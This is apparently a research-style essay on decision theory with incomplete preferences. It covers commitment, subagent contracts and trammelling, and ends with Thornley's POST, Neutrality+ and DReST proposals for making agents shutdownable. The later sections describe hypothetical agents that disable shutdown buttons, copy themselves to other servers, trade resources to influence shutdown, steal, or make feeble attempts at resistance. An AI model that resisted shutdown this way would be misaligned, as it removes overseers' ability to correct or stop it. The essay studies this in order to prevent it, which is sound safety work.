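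This defense holds only if the agent compares expected vectors in the same way throughout and can remember which branch it is on. A patient who cares about averages before the toss but about a balanced result afterwards may prefer (4,4) when the time comes, and commitment would then mean giving up the option the patient prefers. If the agent can't remember its branch, a plan that no other memoryless plan dominates may still have a dominated continuation, as in the task with two rooms and a shared final state. An agent committed to such a plan would be acting against its preferences.

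### What commitment costs

Resolute choice and the Caprice Rule require little memory in small problems. A resolute agent only needs to carry its target vector, or a label for it, from one state to the next. An agent following the Caprice Rule must keep a list of the totals it has turned down, though it can delete any total that another on the list dominates. Losing either record is serious. In the second state of the souring tree, an agent that has forgotten its plan can't work it out again from its preferences, because they permit both (5,1) and (2,2). An agent that maximizes a weighted sum can recalculate and get the same answer.

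Planning from the start also requires a correct model of the tree, including the probabilities. Suppose an agent that doesn't randomize believes the coin lands heads nine times out of ten. Taking (4,4) on both branches is then acceptable, so the agent may commit to it. If the coin is actually fair, the agent has committed to a policy that (5,5) dominates, and it can't detect the mistake from what it observes in a single run.

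Some failures of this kind have little to do with gaps. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen attributes a loss in a tree shaped like the sweetening tree to the agent's ignorance of where moving on would lead. That seems right here. The biased-coin example is harder to dismiss, because fixed positive weights rule out taking (4,4) on both branches, whatever the coin's bias.

It is harder to explain why the agent should stick to a choice that was arbitrary when it made it. In the souring tree, there is a fairly good answer, despite Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs. If the agent switches from (5,1) to (2,2), it ends up with less of both objectives than an option it passed up would have given it, and by its present preferences, keeping to the plan is no worse than switching.

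The answer is weaker in the chance tree. Suppose the agent has chosen the plan worth (5,5) and the coin lands heads. Switching to (4,4) on this branch alone would give it the policy worth (2,7), which was also acceptable at the start. Its policy is dominated only if it would also have switched after tails, and its choice after heads cannot change that. The case for keeping the plan therefore concerns the agent's general disposition, and is strongest for an agent that will face the tree many times or for a designer who chooses how the agent behaves on both branches.

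Committing to a plan within each run may not be enough for such a designer. If the agent picks one of the three acceptable plans uniformly at random before every run, it averages about (4.67, 4.67), which (5,5) dominates. The lottery over policies is dominated even though each policy in it is undominated. To avoid this, the agent has to compare lotteries as well, or keep the same plan across runs.

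In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) consider an agent with imprecise probabilities that is uncertain which decision it will face, like the agent in the chance tree before the toss. They apply the agent's decision theory to its own strategy for picking. They find that some strategies are impermissible even though they always pick an option the theory does not reject, and that picking at random among those options is often one of them. In the chance tree, an agent that tosses another coin to choose on each branch averages (4.5, 4.5), again less than (5, 5).

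Psychologists have also begun to treat arbitrary but consistent choice as something other than a mistake. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses an analysis of rational choice with incomplete preferences to help explain behavior that researchers usually class as anomalous, including sticking with the status quo and the sunk cost effect. This makes it more plausible that a sensible agent could keep to an earlier choice it had no particular reason to make. It does not show that the agent must do so, and an agent that may drop its plan whenever it has no preference against dropping it is replanning.

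The coordination that Pettigrew and colleagues describe is also quite demanding. The strategies that imprecise agents must adopt often conform to expected utility theory, even though the agents' preferences do not single out one utility function or one set of probabilities.

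## Whether a committed agent is a utility maximizer in disguise

An agent that commits to an undominated policy makes choices that are consistent with one another, much as a utility maximizer does. If the two always behaved alike, preferential gaps would have no lasting effect on behavior, and a designer could not rely on those gaps.

### A contract between two subagents

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences are unstable. Wentworth had earlier held that a market of utility maximizers can avoid exploitation without being a utility maximizer. Nate Soares convinced him that the traders would gain by signing contracts with one another, and that these contracts would complete the market's preferences.

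In their example, John and David have to choose one pizza together. Their utilities are:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get three chances to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. The pair therefore acts like one agent with incomplete preferences, which prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

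Before the offers begin, the two could agree to drop both vetoes. They would then have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni were much more common than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy, David would give up a lot and get little back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having a random draw decide, when the two sign, whether each of them drops his veto for good. With the right probabilities, the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before, and pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

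The essay does not specify how likely each offer is. Suppose the pair starts with cheese and every offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The probabilities of ending with each pizza are then:

| | No contract | Both drop their vetoes | John drops his, David drops his with probability 7/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
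| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The randomized contract raises the average utility of both from 3.024 to 3.072, so the original policy is dominated. Dropping both vetoes for certain would also raise both averages, but only because of the particular utilities in the example, since doing so turns some anchovy into pepperoni, which David dislikes. The randomized contract is an improvement for any utilities that preserve the rankings.

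Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Any preferential gap that remains after one option is slightly improved creates such a triple. For example, A could be (2,2), B could be (3,3) and C could be (5,1). They argue that such an agent can always find a randomized commitment that shifts some probability from A to B and leaves C's probability unchanged.

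If no such triple exists, a utility function can represent the preferences. We can group options when the agent has no preference between them. Without such a triple, an agent that prefers one option in a group to one in another must prefer every option in the first group to every option in the second. We can then number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a utility maximizer has no incentive to change its preferences by commitment.

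The contract improves the probabilities, but a single run can turn out worse. Suppose the pair holds mushroom, David has kept his veto under the randomized contract, and the last two offers are anchovy and then pepperoni. Without the contract, they would refuse anchovy and take pepperoni. With it, they take anchovy and then can't switch to pepperoni, so John's utility is 1 instead of 3.

Ranking pizzas also doesn't make an agent an expected utility maximizer, because that requires consistent choices among gambles too. When a commenter raised the independence axiom, which governs such choices, Wentworth replied that he had not studied it much.

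### What the contract takes for granted

John and David are farsighted when they sign the contract but shortsighted when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that it could arise if a designer, or a process such as evolution or training, sets the preferences of an agent that then trades without looking ahead.

A pair that looked ahead while trading would sometimes accept a worse pizza to swap it later. For instance, mushroom pizza would be worth having if many vegetarians were offering sausage for it. Its value would fall as time ran out, or if the pair learned there were fewer vegetarians than expected, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking of pizzas.

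Commenting on the essay, Elliott Thornley objects that the argument depends on the veto rule. A farsighted agent following his Caprice Rule trades mushroom for anchovy if it knows it can then get pepperoni, so it already makes the improvement that the contract was supposed to bring. A shortsighted agent never finds out what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Its designer might still want to complete those preferences, but that is a weaker conclusion than that advanced agents will complete their own.

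Thornley adds that completing the preferences may not even help. Suppose a shortsighted agent must choose between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing B would later let it get A+, an improved A. In the other, choosing A would later let it get B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the probability that it misses an improved version of what it chose is

$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5$$

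whatever p is. If the situation with A+ has a probability of 0.6, always choosing B reduces the risk to 0.4, and only foresight can reduce it further.

Wentworth replies that a farsighted agent may still not know which trades it will get. Thornley answers that the agent can predict its own later choices and treat each action as a gamble. Suppose an agent holding B has a 50% chance of being able to swap it for A+, and would accept the swap with probability p. Choosing B then gives A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. If the agent prefers either this gamble or A, it chooses the one it prefers. If it has no preference between them, neither choice is dominated.

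This protects each choice, given what the agent expects to do later, but it does not make the later choices fit together. In the chance tree, an agent that correctly predicts it will take (4,4) on both branches can avoid this only by committing to different choices before the toss. So uncertainty about future offers strengthens the case for commitment.

The contract also assumes that John and David agree on how likely the offers are. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities that both find acceptable, although they could make bets or buy insurance from each other. Commenters point out that contracts can be expensive, and that private information can prevent mutually beneficial trades, a result known as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. These obstacles matter less for a single agent whose "subagents" are just a way to describe its preferences than they do for real markets. The exception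 is an agent whose gaps come from imprecise probabilities, because its subagents differ in their beliefs by definition.

Finally, the relevant offers must have some chance of being made. If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, the contract changes nothing, and the pair has no reason to sign it. Wentworth suspects that examples with small decision trees implicitly give most trades a probability of zero, which makes gaps look more stable than they are.

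### Weights that support a policy

The same conclusion follows from geometry, without contracts. If John's utility has weight w and David's has weight 1 − w, pepperoni scores 2 + w, anchovy 3 − 2w and mushroom 1 + w. Refusing to swap mushroom for anchovy makes sense only if w is at least 2/3, and refusing to swap anchovy for pepperoni only if w is at most 1/3, so no w justifies both vetoes. Any w between 1/3 and 2/3 gives the ranking from the contract. At exactly 1/3, anchovy and pepperoni tie, so the randomized contract in the table maximizes the weighted sum whether or not David keeps his veto.

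Qiu and colleagues proved that if the agent may randomize, every undominated policy maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives for some strictly positive weights. Randomizing makes the set of attainable value vectors convex, meaning that any point on the straight line between two attainable vectors is also attainable. On a graph with one objective on each axis, no attainable vector lies above and to the right of an undominated vector **V**. Because the set is convex, we can draw a straight line through **V** with all the attainable vectors on one side and all the vectors that dominate **V** on the other. The slope of this line gives the weights. With finitely many states and actions, the set has flat sides and finitely many corners, so the weights can all be positive.

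Deterministic policies occupy the corners of the Pareto front. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* proves this for discounted tasks, and Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove it for tasks scored by long-run average cost. They also show that neighboring corners differ in what the agent does in just one state. The chance tree has the same pattern. When the weight on the first objective rises past 0.6, the best policy's payoffs change from (5,5) to (7,2), and the agent changes only its choice after tails.

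The weights need not be the agent's reason for its choice. Luo and Pappas show that the best policy for any goal that strictly improves with each objective is on the Pareto front, even if the goal is not a weighted sum. For example, an agent that wants the highest product of its two average totals and must choose among (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4) will toss a fair coin between the first two. This policy maximizes the equally weighted sum, but so does always taking (10,0), so equal weights do not explain why the agent tosses a coin.

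If the agent may not randomize, the attainable set can be non-convex, which is why no weights select (4,4) from this menu. Other utility functions do select it, such as the smaller of x₁ − 4 and x₂ − 4, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two objectives. This function scores (4,4) at 0 and the other two options at −4. The same construction works for any undominated vector, because every other available vector is lower on at least one objective. We therefore learn very little about an agent from the fact that its choice in one problem maximizes some utility function. The claim becomes informative only when the same function has to fit many problems.

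### From one problem to the next

Suppose an agent chooses (5,1) over (3,3) on Monday and (2,2) over (5,1) on Tuesday. These are the conflicting choices from the souring tree. The first requires a weight above 0.5 on the first objective and the second requires a weight below 0.25, so no single set of weights describes the agent. But neither choice was dominated, and if the two problems are unrelated, the agent has done nothing wrong by its own preferences.

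If the rewards add up, the four possible totals are:

| Monday | Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (5,1) | (5,1) | (10,2) |
| (3,3) | (5,1) | (8,4) |
| (3,3) | (2,2) | (5,5) |
| (5,1) | (2,2) | (7,3) |

The agent ends up with (7,3), which (8,4) dominates. To avoid this, it needs choices whose combined total over both days is undominated. An agent that applies the same fixed positive weights on both days needs no foresight, since its choices always lead to one of the other three totals. An agent with gaps in its preferences has to know on Monday what options it will have on Tuesday, or work out on Tuesday what totals it could have had.

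An agent that does this on Tuesday will refuse (2,2) after taking (5,1) on Monday, although its preferences between the two have not changed. This is trammelling, in which an earlier choice restricts a later one, and the agent now behaves as if it preferred (5,1). But if Tuesday's options were (5,1) and (5.5,0), it could still take either, because the dividing weight is 2/3 and Monday's choice is consistent with weights both above and below 2/3.

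Thornley accepts that the Caprice Rule can fill in an agent's preferences over time, but he says they become complete only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of choices, which may take a long time or never happen. He also concedes that he had not solved one problem. An agent with gaps in its preferences may be indifferent to filling them, in which case it has no reason to protect them.

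### Permitted choices and actual choices

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen argues that an agent can carry out a plan without having completed its preferences. He relies on Richard Bradley's distinction between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent does. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it chose that direction arbitrarily, so its walking there does not mean that it prefers hay to water.

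In the souring tree, an agent that follows Petersen's rule, DSM, will not take (2,2) after moving on, because taking (3,3) was a better plan. An observer might think that moving on has given the agent a preference for (5,1) over (2,2), but Petersen and Eric Chen, who co-wrote this part of the essay, reply that (2,2) was unacceptable from the start, so the agent has lost no option it would have accepted before. They argue that this holds whenever the agent knows the tree, including its chance events, because everything it later does was already part of an acceptable plan.

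Petersen acknowledges that this argument is conceptual. His theorems about trammelling concern agents that do not know the whole tree. Suppose an agent believes it has only one choice to make, between (3,3) and (5,1), and it takes (5,1). It then discovers that it can swap this for (2,2), which it had never considered. Petersen extends DSM so that the agent may not choose anything worse than an option it knew it had earlier. Since (2,2) is worse than (3,3), the agent must keep (5,1), even though it has a gap between (5,1) and (2,2). Petersen counts this as trammelling.

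He proves three limits on it for trees without chance:

- If the newly discovered branches contain only outcomes that the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs.
- If new outcomes appear and preferences are transitive, the agent can still choose freely among available outcomes that have gaps between them, as long as it prefers no other outcome in the tree to any of them.
- If the outcomes also divide into comparability classes, the number of outcomes among which the agent's choice is sure to remain free is at least the number of classes.

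A comparability class is a group of outcomes that the agent can compare with one another but not with anything outside the group. For example, someone might be choosing among ten accounting jobs and ten clown jobs, all with different salaries. They prefer higher salaries within each career but have no preference between any accounting job and any clown job. Each career is one class, so they are always free to choose between the best-paid accounting job and the best-paid clown job.

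The theorem guarantees nothing about the other 18 jobs. If this person turns down the best accounting job and later finds a worse one, they have to refuse it, no matter which clown job is the alternative. Petersen describes the result as a permanent limit on how far an agent can complete its preferences. How reassuring this is depends on whether the important gaps are between the best options in each class or between lesser ones.

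The class-based limit does not apply to value vectors under Pareto dominance. Both (5,1) and (3,3) dominate (2,1), so all three would have to be in the same class, but the agent cannot compare (5,1) with (3,3). The result about unbeaten outcomes does apply, because dominance is transitive.

Petersen's extended rule also ignores what would have followed from the options the agent passed up. An agent that did not expect Tuesday's choice knew only about (3,3) and (5,1) on Monday. A total of (7,3) is not worse than either, so the rule allows the agent to take (2,2) on Tuesday and finish with (7,3), although (8,4) had been possible. Fixed positive weights would have prevented this loss, so the agent's ignorance of the tree does not fully explain it.

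### Completion at time zero

Wentworth replies in the comments on Petersen's essay that the difference between required and actual choices doesn't matter for his purposes. As he understands DSM, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences. We may not know in advance which preferences these will be, but they are still complete. On this view, all the trammelling has happened at time zero. Wentworth is thinking of AI systems that should stay neutral about being shut down, where the concern is what the system ends up doing.

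Petersen answers that the set of acceptable options has not shrunk, and that this affects what we should predict. Suppose an agent has to choose from (2,2), (3,3) and (5,1), and we know that it might take either (3,3) or (5,1). A utility function can account for this only if it assigns those two options the same utility. Now replace (2,2) with (6,1). The function has to rank (6,1) above (5,1), and therefore also above (3,3), so it predicts that the agent will take (6,1). But an agent with incomplete preferences might still take (3,3), so no utility function can account for what such an agent might choose from both menus.

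Wentworth then asks which preferences an observer would infer from the agent's behavior, as opposed to the ones its designer gave it. Petersen replies that an agent's choice under uncertainty depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences, so the observer can't uniquely determine either from the choice alone.

Wentworth agrees in general, but thinks that some behavior reveals a preferential gap. Suppose an agent will not pay to swap A for an improved B, or B for an improved A, but will pay to improve either one. No utility function would produce this pattern. He wants to know whether a capable agent following DSM could maintain it. Petersen had not proved that it could, though he saw his limits on trammelling as a reason for optimism.

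Standard revealed preference theory cannot settle whether a committed agent is really maximizing utility because, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out, it assumes that preferences are complete. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), Eliaz and Ok weakened the theory's main consistency condition in 2006 so that incomplete preferences could also explain choices. But these explanations are harder to test. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) show that when researchers cannot control which menus people choose from, checking whether the choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard.

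Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *Consequences of comparability*, argue from the logic of comparative terms that all agents, rational or not, have complete preferences. If they are right, no agent has gaps in its preferences, so the dispute over whether a committed agent loses them does not arise.

### One run, many runs and dispositions

Wentworth and Petersen are partly making claims about different things. Wentworth claims that from time zero on, an agent carrying out a plan acts as if it had complete preferences. This is true of a single run, but it is easy to satisfy, because some utility function fits any one undominated outcome. Petersen's claim is about the agent's dispositions, meaning what it might have done instead. The mule could have gone to the water, but we can't learn this by watching it walk to the hay once.

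The pizza contract concerns frequencies over many runs, or the probabilities before a single one. This is where gaps can be costly, and Petersen's two menus show how. Suppose each menu comes up half the time, and the agent tosses a fair coin between (3,3) and the best alternative, which is (5,1) on one menu and (6,1) on the other:

| | Menu with (5,1) | Menu with (6,1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
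| Toss a coin each time | (3,3) or (5,1) | (3,3) or (6,1) | (4.25, 2) |
| Coordinate the two choices | (3,3) | (6,1) | (4.5, 2) |

Both policies yield (3,3) half the time, but in the other half the second always yields (6,1), while the first sometimes yields (5,1). The pizza contract works the same way, with anchovy in place of (3,3). Such an improvement is possible whenever an agent sometimes takes (5,1) from one menu and sometimes takes (3,3) from the other. So the behavior that would reveal the agent's gap across these menus is a dominated policy, provided the agent knows both menus might come up and cares about its overall chances.

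Such an agent can avoid the loss by deciding in advance what it will take from each menu. It still has several acceptable plans, such as always taking (3,3) or always taking the alternative. But as in the chance tree, it must not pick a plan at random before every run, because a coin toss between those two plans again averages (4.25, 2). If it also coordinates its choices across runs, they will fit a single set of weights, so Wentworth and Lorell are right about agents of this kind.

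An agent that judges each run only by its outcome has no such reason to coordinate, since it never chooses an option that is worse than another available one. A price on every swap can also preserve a gap, because the trick then works only for an agent that averages its rewards, and only if the improvement from (5,1) to (6,1) is worth more than the price of the swaps that produce it.

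## Agents trained to be neutral about when they are shut down

Whether an agent keeps the gaps in its preferences matters in practice for Elliott Thornley's proposed solution to the "shutdown problem". Thornley states this as the problem of designing an agent that

- shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button
- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button
- otherwise pursues its goals competently

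The game-playing program MuZero doesn't resist being shut down, because it doesn't know that people can turn it off and couldn't stop them if it did. An agent that controls a robot or works on the internet might know this, and it might be able to disable its shutdown button or copy itself to another server. Many goals would give it a reason to do so, since it can usually achieve more while it is running. Thornley wants a solution that works even if developers fail to give the agent the goals they intended.

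### Why a preference about the button leads to interference

In Thornley's model, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. These actions change the probability that someone presses the button, but not what happens if someone presses it or if no one does.

According to his First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause that. Suppose the button stays unpressed with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.9 if the agent tries to prevent the press, and 0.1 if the agent tries to cause it. An agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, because that gives the highest probability of the outcome it prefers.

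The theorem's conditions are weaker than the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility. The agent's preference between two lotteries (probability distributions over courses of events) must not depend on what else is available. The agent must also judge each action by what it predicts will follow, prefer a higher chance of the outcome it prefers, and have no objection to manipulating the button in itself.

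An agent that meets these conditions is safe only if it has no preference between the two outcomes. If its preferences are complete, it must then be indifferent, and a small improvement to either outcome ends that indifference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between collecting two coins before an early shutdown and three coins before a late one. It will try to cause the early shutdown if it can collect an extra coin before it, and try to prevent the early shutdown if the extra coin is only available later.

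Thornley's Second Theorem generalizes this by showing that agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. The Third Theorem adds that patient agents will accept losses now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. Thornley, Roman and colleagues point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) that such theorems assume complete preferences. Thornley proposes giving up this assumption, an approach that David Thorstad criticizes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

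### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

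For example, suppose an agent can collect one or two coins before an early shutdown, or one or three coins before a late one. For a given shutdown time, it prefers more coins. But it has no preference between one coin early and three coins late, or between two coins early and three late. This lack of preference is a gap because adding a coin to the early option doesn't create a preference. In Petersen's terms, options with the same shutdown time form a comparability class.

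Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition is more specific than maximality as described earlier, which does not specify how the agent picks among permitted options.

One worry about this definition is that the agent will choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that, outside simple training environments, agents choose between lotteries, not trajectories. A competent agent gives every trajectory length some positive probability whatever it does. If it gave a length zero probability, no evidence could change its mind, and it would accept ruinous bets against that length. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore what he calls same-length lotteries, in which the same lengths are possible but may have different probabilities.

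He extends POST to lotteries by requiring that the agent have preferences only between same-length lotteries. Developers could train for this directly, but he also derives it from POST and three further conditions. One of these conditions is Negative Dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson reject. Under POST, the agent has no preference between outcomes of different lengths, so Negative Dominance rules out a preference between two lotteries with no possible length in common.

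Some lotteries share only part of their possible lengths. For these, Thornley uses the condition that preferences never form a cycle, together with one he calls Non-Arbitrariness. If the agent has any preference between partly overlapping lotteries, Non-Arbitrariness requires it to prefer a gamble that is very likely to give a better trajectory and never gives a worse one. The table shows how this leads to a cycle in a simplified case, where a probability of two thirds counts as likely enough. The three states are equally likely:

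| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each gamble from A to E is better than the next in two states and incomparable in the third, and F is better than A in the same way. The agent would therefore have to prefer A to B, B to C and so on, and F to A. Similar tables with more states produce the same kind of cycle for stricter thresholds.

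### Neutrality

The next condition is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make some of them more likely. Thornley imagines a shop that gives away ice cream and picks the flavor by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavors has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel. He calls the condition If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, or ILPACS.

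ILPACS implies Neutrality when it is applied to trajectory lengths. Under Neutrality, the agent always chooses one lottery over another if both have the same possible lengths and it likes the first at least as much as the second given each length, and more given some length. The proof splits each lottery into one part per length. The agent has no preference between parts of different lengths, so ILPACS rules out accepting a worse part in order to shift probability between lengths.

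Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip:

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes after step 1 | Paperclips if shutdown comes after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting at either length. If each possible length is treated as an objective, allowing shutdown, with payoffs (1,3), Pareto-dominates resisting, with payoffs (0,2).

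Dominance reasoning can go wrong when a choice affects how likely each outcome is. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, someone asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not the windshield ends up smashed, the driver would rather have kept the $10, but paying makes sense because it greatly reduces the chance of damage. Thornley replies that the driver prefers paying and having an intact windshield to keeping the money and having a smashed one. An agent with POST has no corresponding preference for a later shutdown.

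Neutrality prevents resistance only if, for every way of resisting shutdown, some way of allowing it is at least as good given each length and better given some length. Thornley thinks this condition almost always holds, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. When it holds, an agent that follows maximality never resists.

### Neutrality+

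Neutrality about when shutdown happens leaves many ordinary decisions open. Suppose an agent making money for a user can choose Exploit, which earns $1 at the first step and nothing later, or Invest, which earns nothing at the first step and $3 at the second if the agent is still running. Exploit earns more if the agent is shut down before the second step, and Invest earns more if it isn't, so neither dominates.

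Neutrality+ settles such cases. In the abstract of the July 2026 revision, Thornley summarizes it as maximizing expected utility while ignoring the probability distribution over lengths. More exactly, if X and Y have the same finite set of possible lengths I, the agent always chooses X over Y when

$$\sum_{l\in I} u_l(X_l) > \sum_{l\in I} u_l(Y_l)$$

Here X_l is lottery X conditional on the trajectory having length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for that length. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length under X. If utility is the number of dollars, Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3 and Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2.

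The derivation starts from Neutrality and adds four conditions:

- Within each length, the agent's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness. This gives a utility function for each length.
- The Ramsey Yardstick puts these functions on a common scale. For example, developers can train the agent to be indifferent between two coin tosses, one paying $1 only if shutdown is early and the other paying $1 only if it is late. An extra dollar then counts equally at both lengths.
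- Weak preference is transitive.
- If two lotteries give each length the same probability, mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, neither creates nor removes indifference.

The proof can be followed with Invest and Exploit:

1. Construct a lottery A that gives each length a probability of one half and is worth 0 if shutdown is early and 2.5 if it is late. Invest is worth 0 and 3, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest to A.
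2. Move one unit of value from the late outcome to the early one. The new lottery, B, is worth 1 and 1.5. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between A and B.
3. Exploit is worth 1 and 1, so by Neutrality the agent prefers B to Exploit.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

If there are more than two lengths, the proof repeats the second step for one pair at a time. The mixing condition keeps the agent indifferent when the other lengths are included.

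Neutrality+ therefore ranks every pair of lotteries with the same finite set of possible lengths. If two such lotteries have equal sums, any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it, so a tie is not a gap. The remaining gaps are between lotteries where some length is possible under one but not the other. For example, there is a gap between a guaranteed early shutdown and a guaranteed late one, and between a guaranteed early shutdown and a coin toss between early and late. Lotteries with infinitely many possible lengths need a careful choice of scales.

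Thornley's argument implies that a competent agent never faces those remaining gaps in its preferences once it is deployed. He accepts that its preferences over its actual options will be complete. Training creates the gaps by offering the agent choices between definite lengths of time before shutdown, and the gaps later lead it to ignore the probability of each length.

The agent still isn't an expected utility maximizer, because it violates the independence axiom. It has one objective for each trajectory length and gives each a fixed positive weight. Those weights guarantee an undominated policy only if each objective is an expected sum. These objectives are values conditional on trajectory length, which are not expected sums, so objections from sequential choice may still apply.

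### What ignoring the probabilities costs

A neutral+ agent behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die. Such a person still makes plans, invests and avoids injury. The agent can avoid damage too, because a trajectory's length is the time until a shutdown signal. For a trash-collecting robot, being hit by a car is a bad outcome within a trajectory of a given length, so the robot can wait for a gap in the traffic.

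However, the agent doesn't adjust its plans to the actual risk of shutdown. If early shutdown were 99% likely, Exploit would earn $1.00 on average and Invest would earn $0.03, but their Neutrality+ scores would still be 2 and 3. Developers can change the scales so that the agent acts as if early shutdown were likely, but they have to choose those scales in training.

The agent can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, it can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and it will make another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, so it earns about $3 on average, compared with about $100 for working. The agent still steals, because stealing gives it an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to value stealing less. POST would have to work the first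 time, but developers could correct the agent's other goals by trial and error.

Resisting shutdown may also take little effort. An agent could block its shutdown button by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut it down. A harder case arises if surviving after resisting would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose allowing shutdown is again worth 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, but resisting is worth 0 and 10. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice. On equal scales, Neutrality+ favors resisting, which totals 10, over allowing shutdown, which totals 4.

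Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of its power. In his numbers, a feeble attempt is worth 0 and 11, and raises the probability of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects most agents to be less sure about whether people will let them continue than about how powerful they are, so surviving after allowing shutdown would be the better news. These predictions about what agents will believe don't follow from Neutrality+.

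### Training with discounted rewards for repeated lengths

To train for POST, developers can use a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same environment many times. Each run is a mini-episode, and a series of them is a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, collecting a coin of value c earns

$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

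where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1
- n is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same length
- k is the number of available lengths
- m is the largest total coin value available at the chosen length

Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two trajectory lengths, long and short. If an agent chose the long trajectory in its first two mini-episodes, its next reward is multiplied by 0.9 for choosing long again, or by 1.11 for choosing short.

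The agent can't tell which mini-episode it is in or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. If it chooses the long trajectory with probability p in each of two mini-episodes, it switches length with probability 2p(1 − p). Its second reward is multiplied by 1.05 if it switches and by 0.95 if it doesn't. The chance of switching is highest at p = 0.5, so the best policy chooses each length half the time. Dividing by m makes the best result at each length worth the same. More coins still mean more reward at either length, so the best policy also collects as many as it can.

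Thornley and colleagues measure these two parts of the behavior separately. If L is the length of the trajectory that policy π produces and C is the discounted value of the coins it collects, the measures are

$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_l \Pr\nolimits_\pi(L=l)\,\log_2 \Pr\nolimits_\pi(L=l)$$

$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_l \Pr\nolimits_\pi(L=l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi(C\mid L=l)}{\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}(C\mid L=l)}$$

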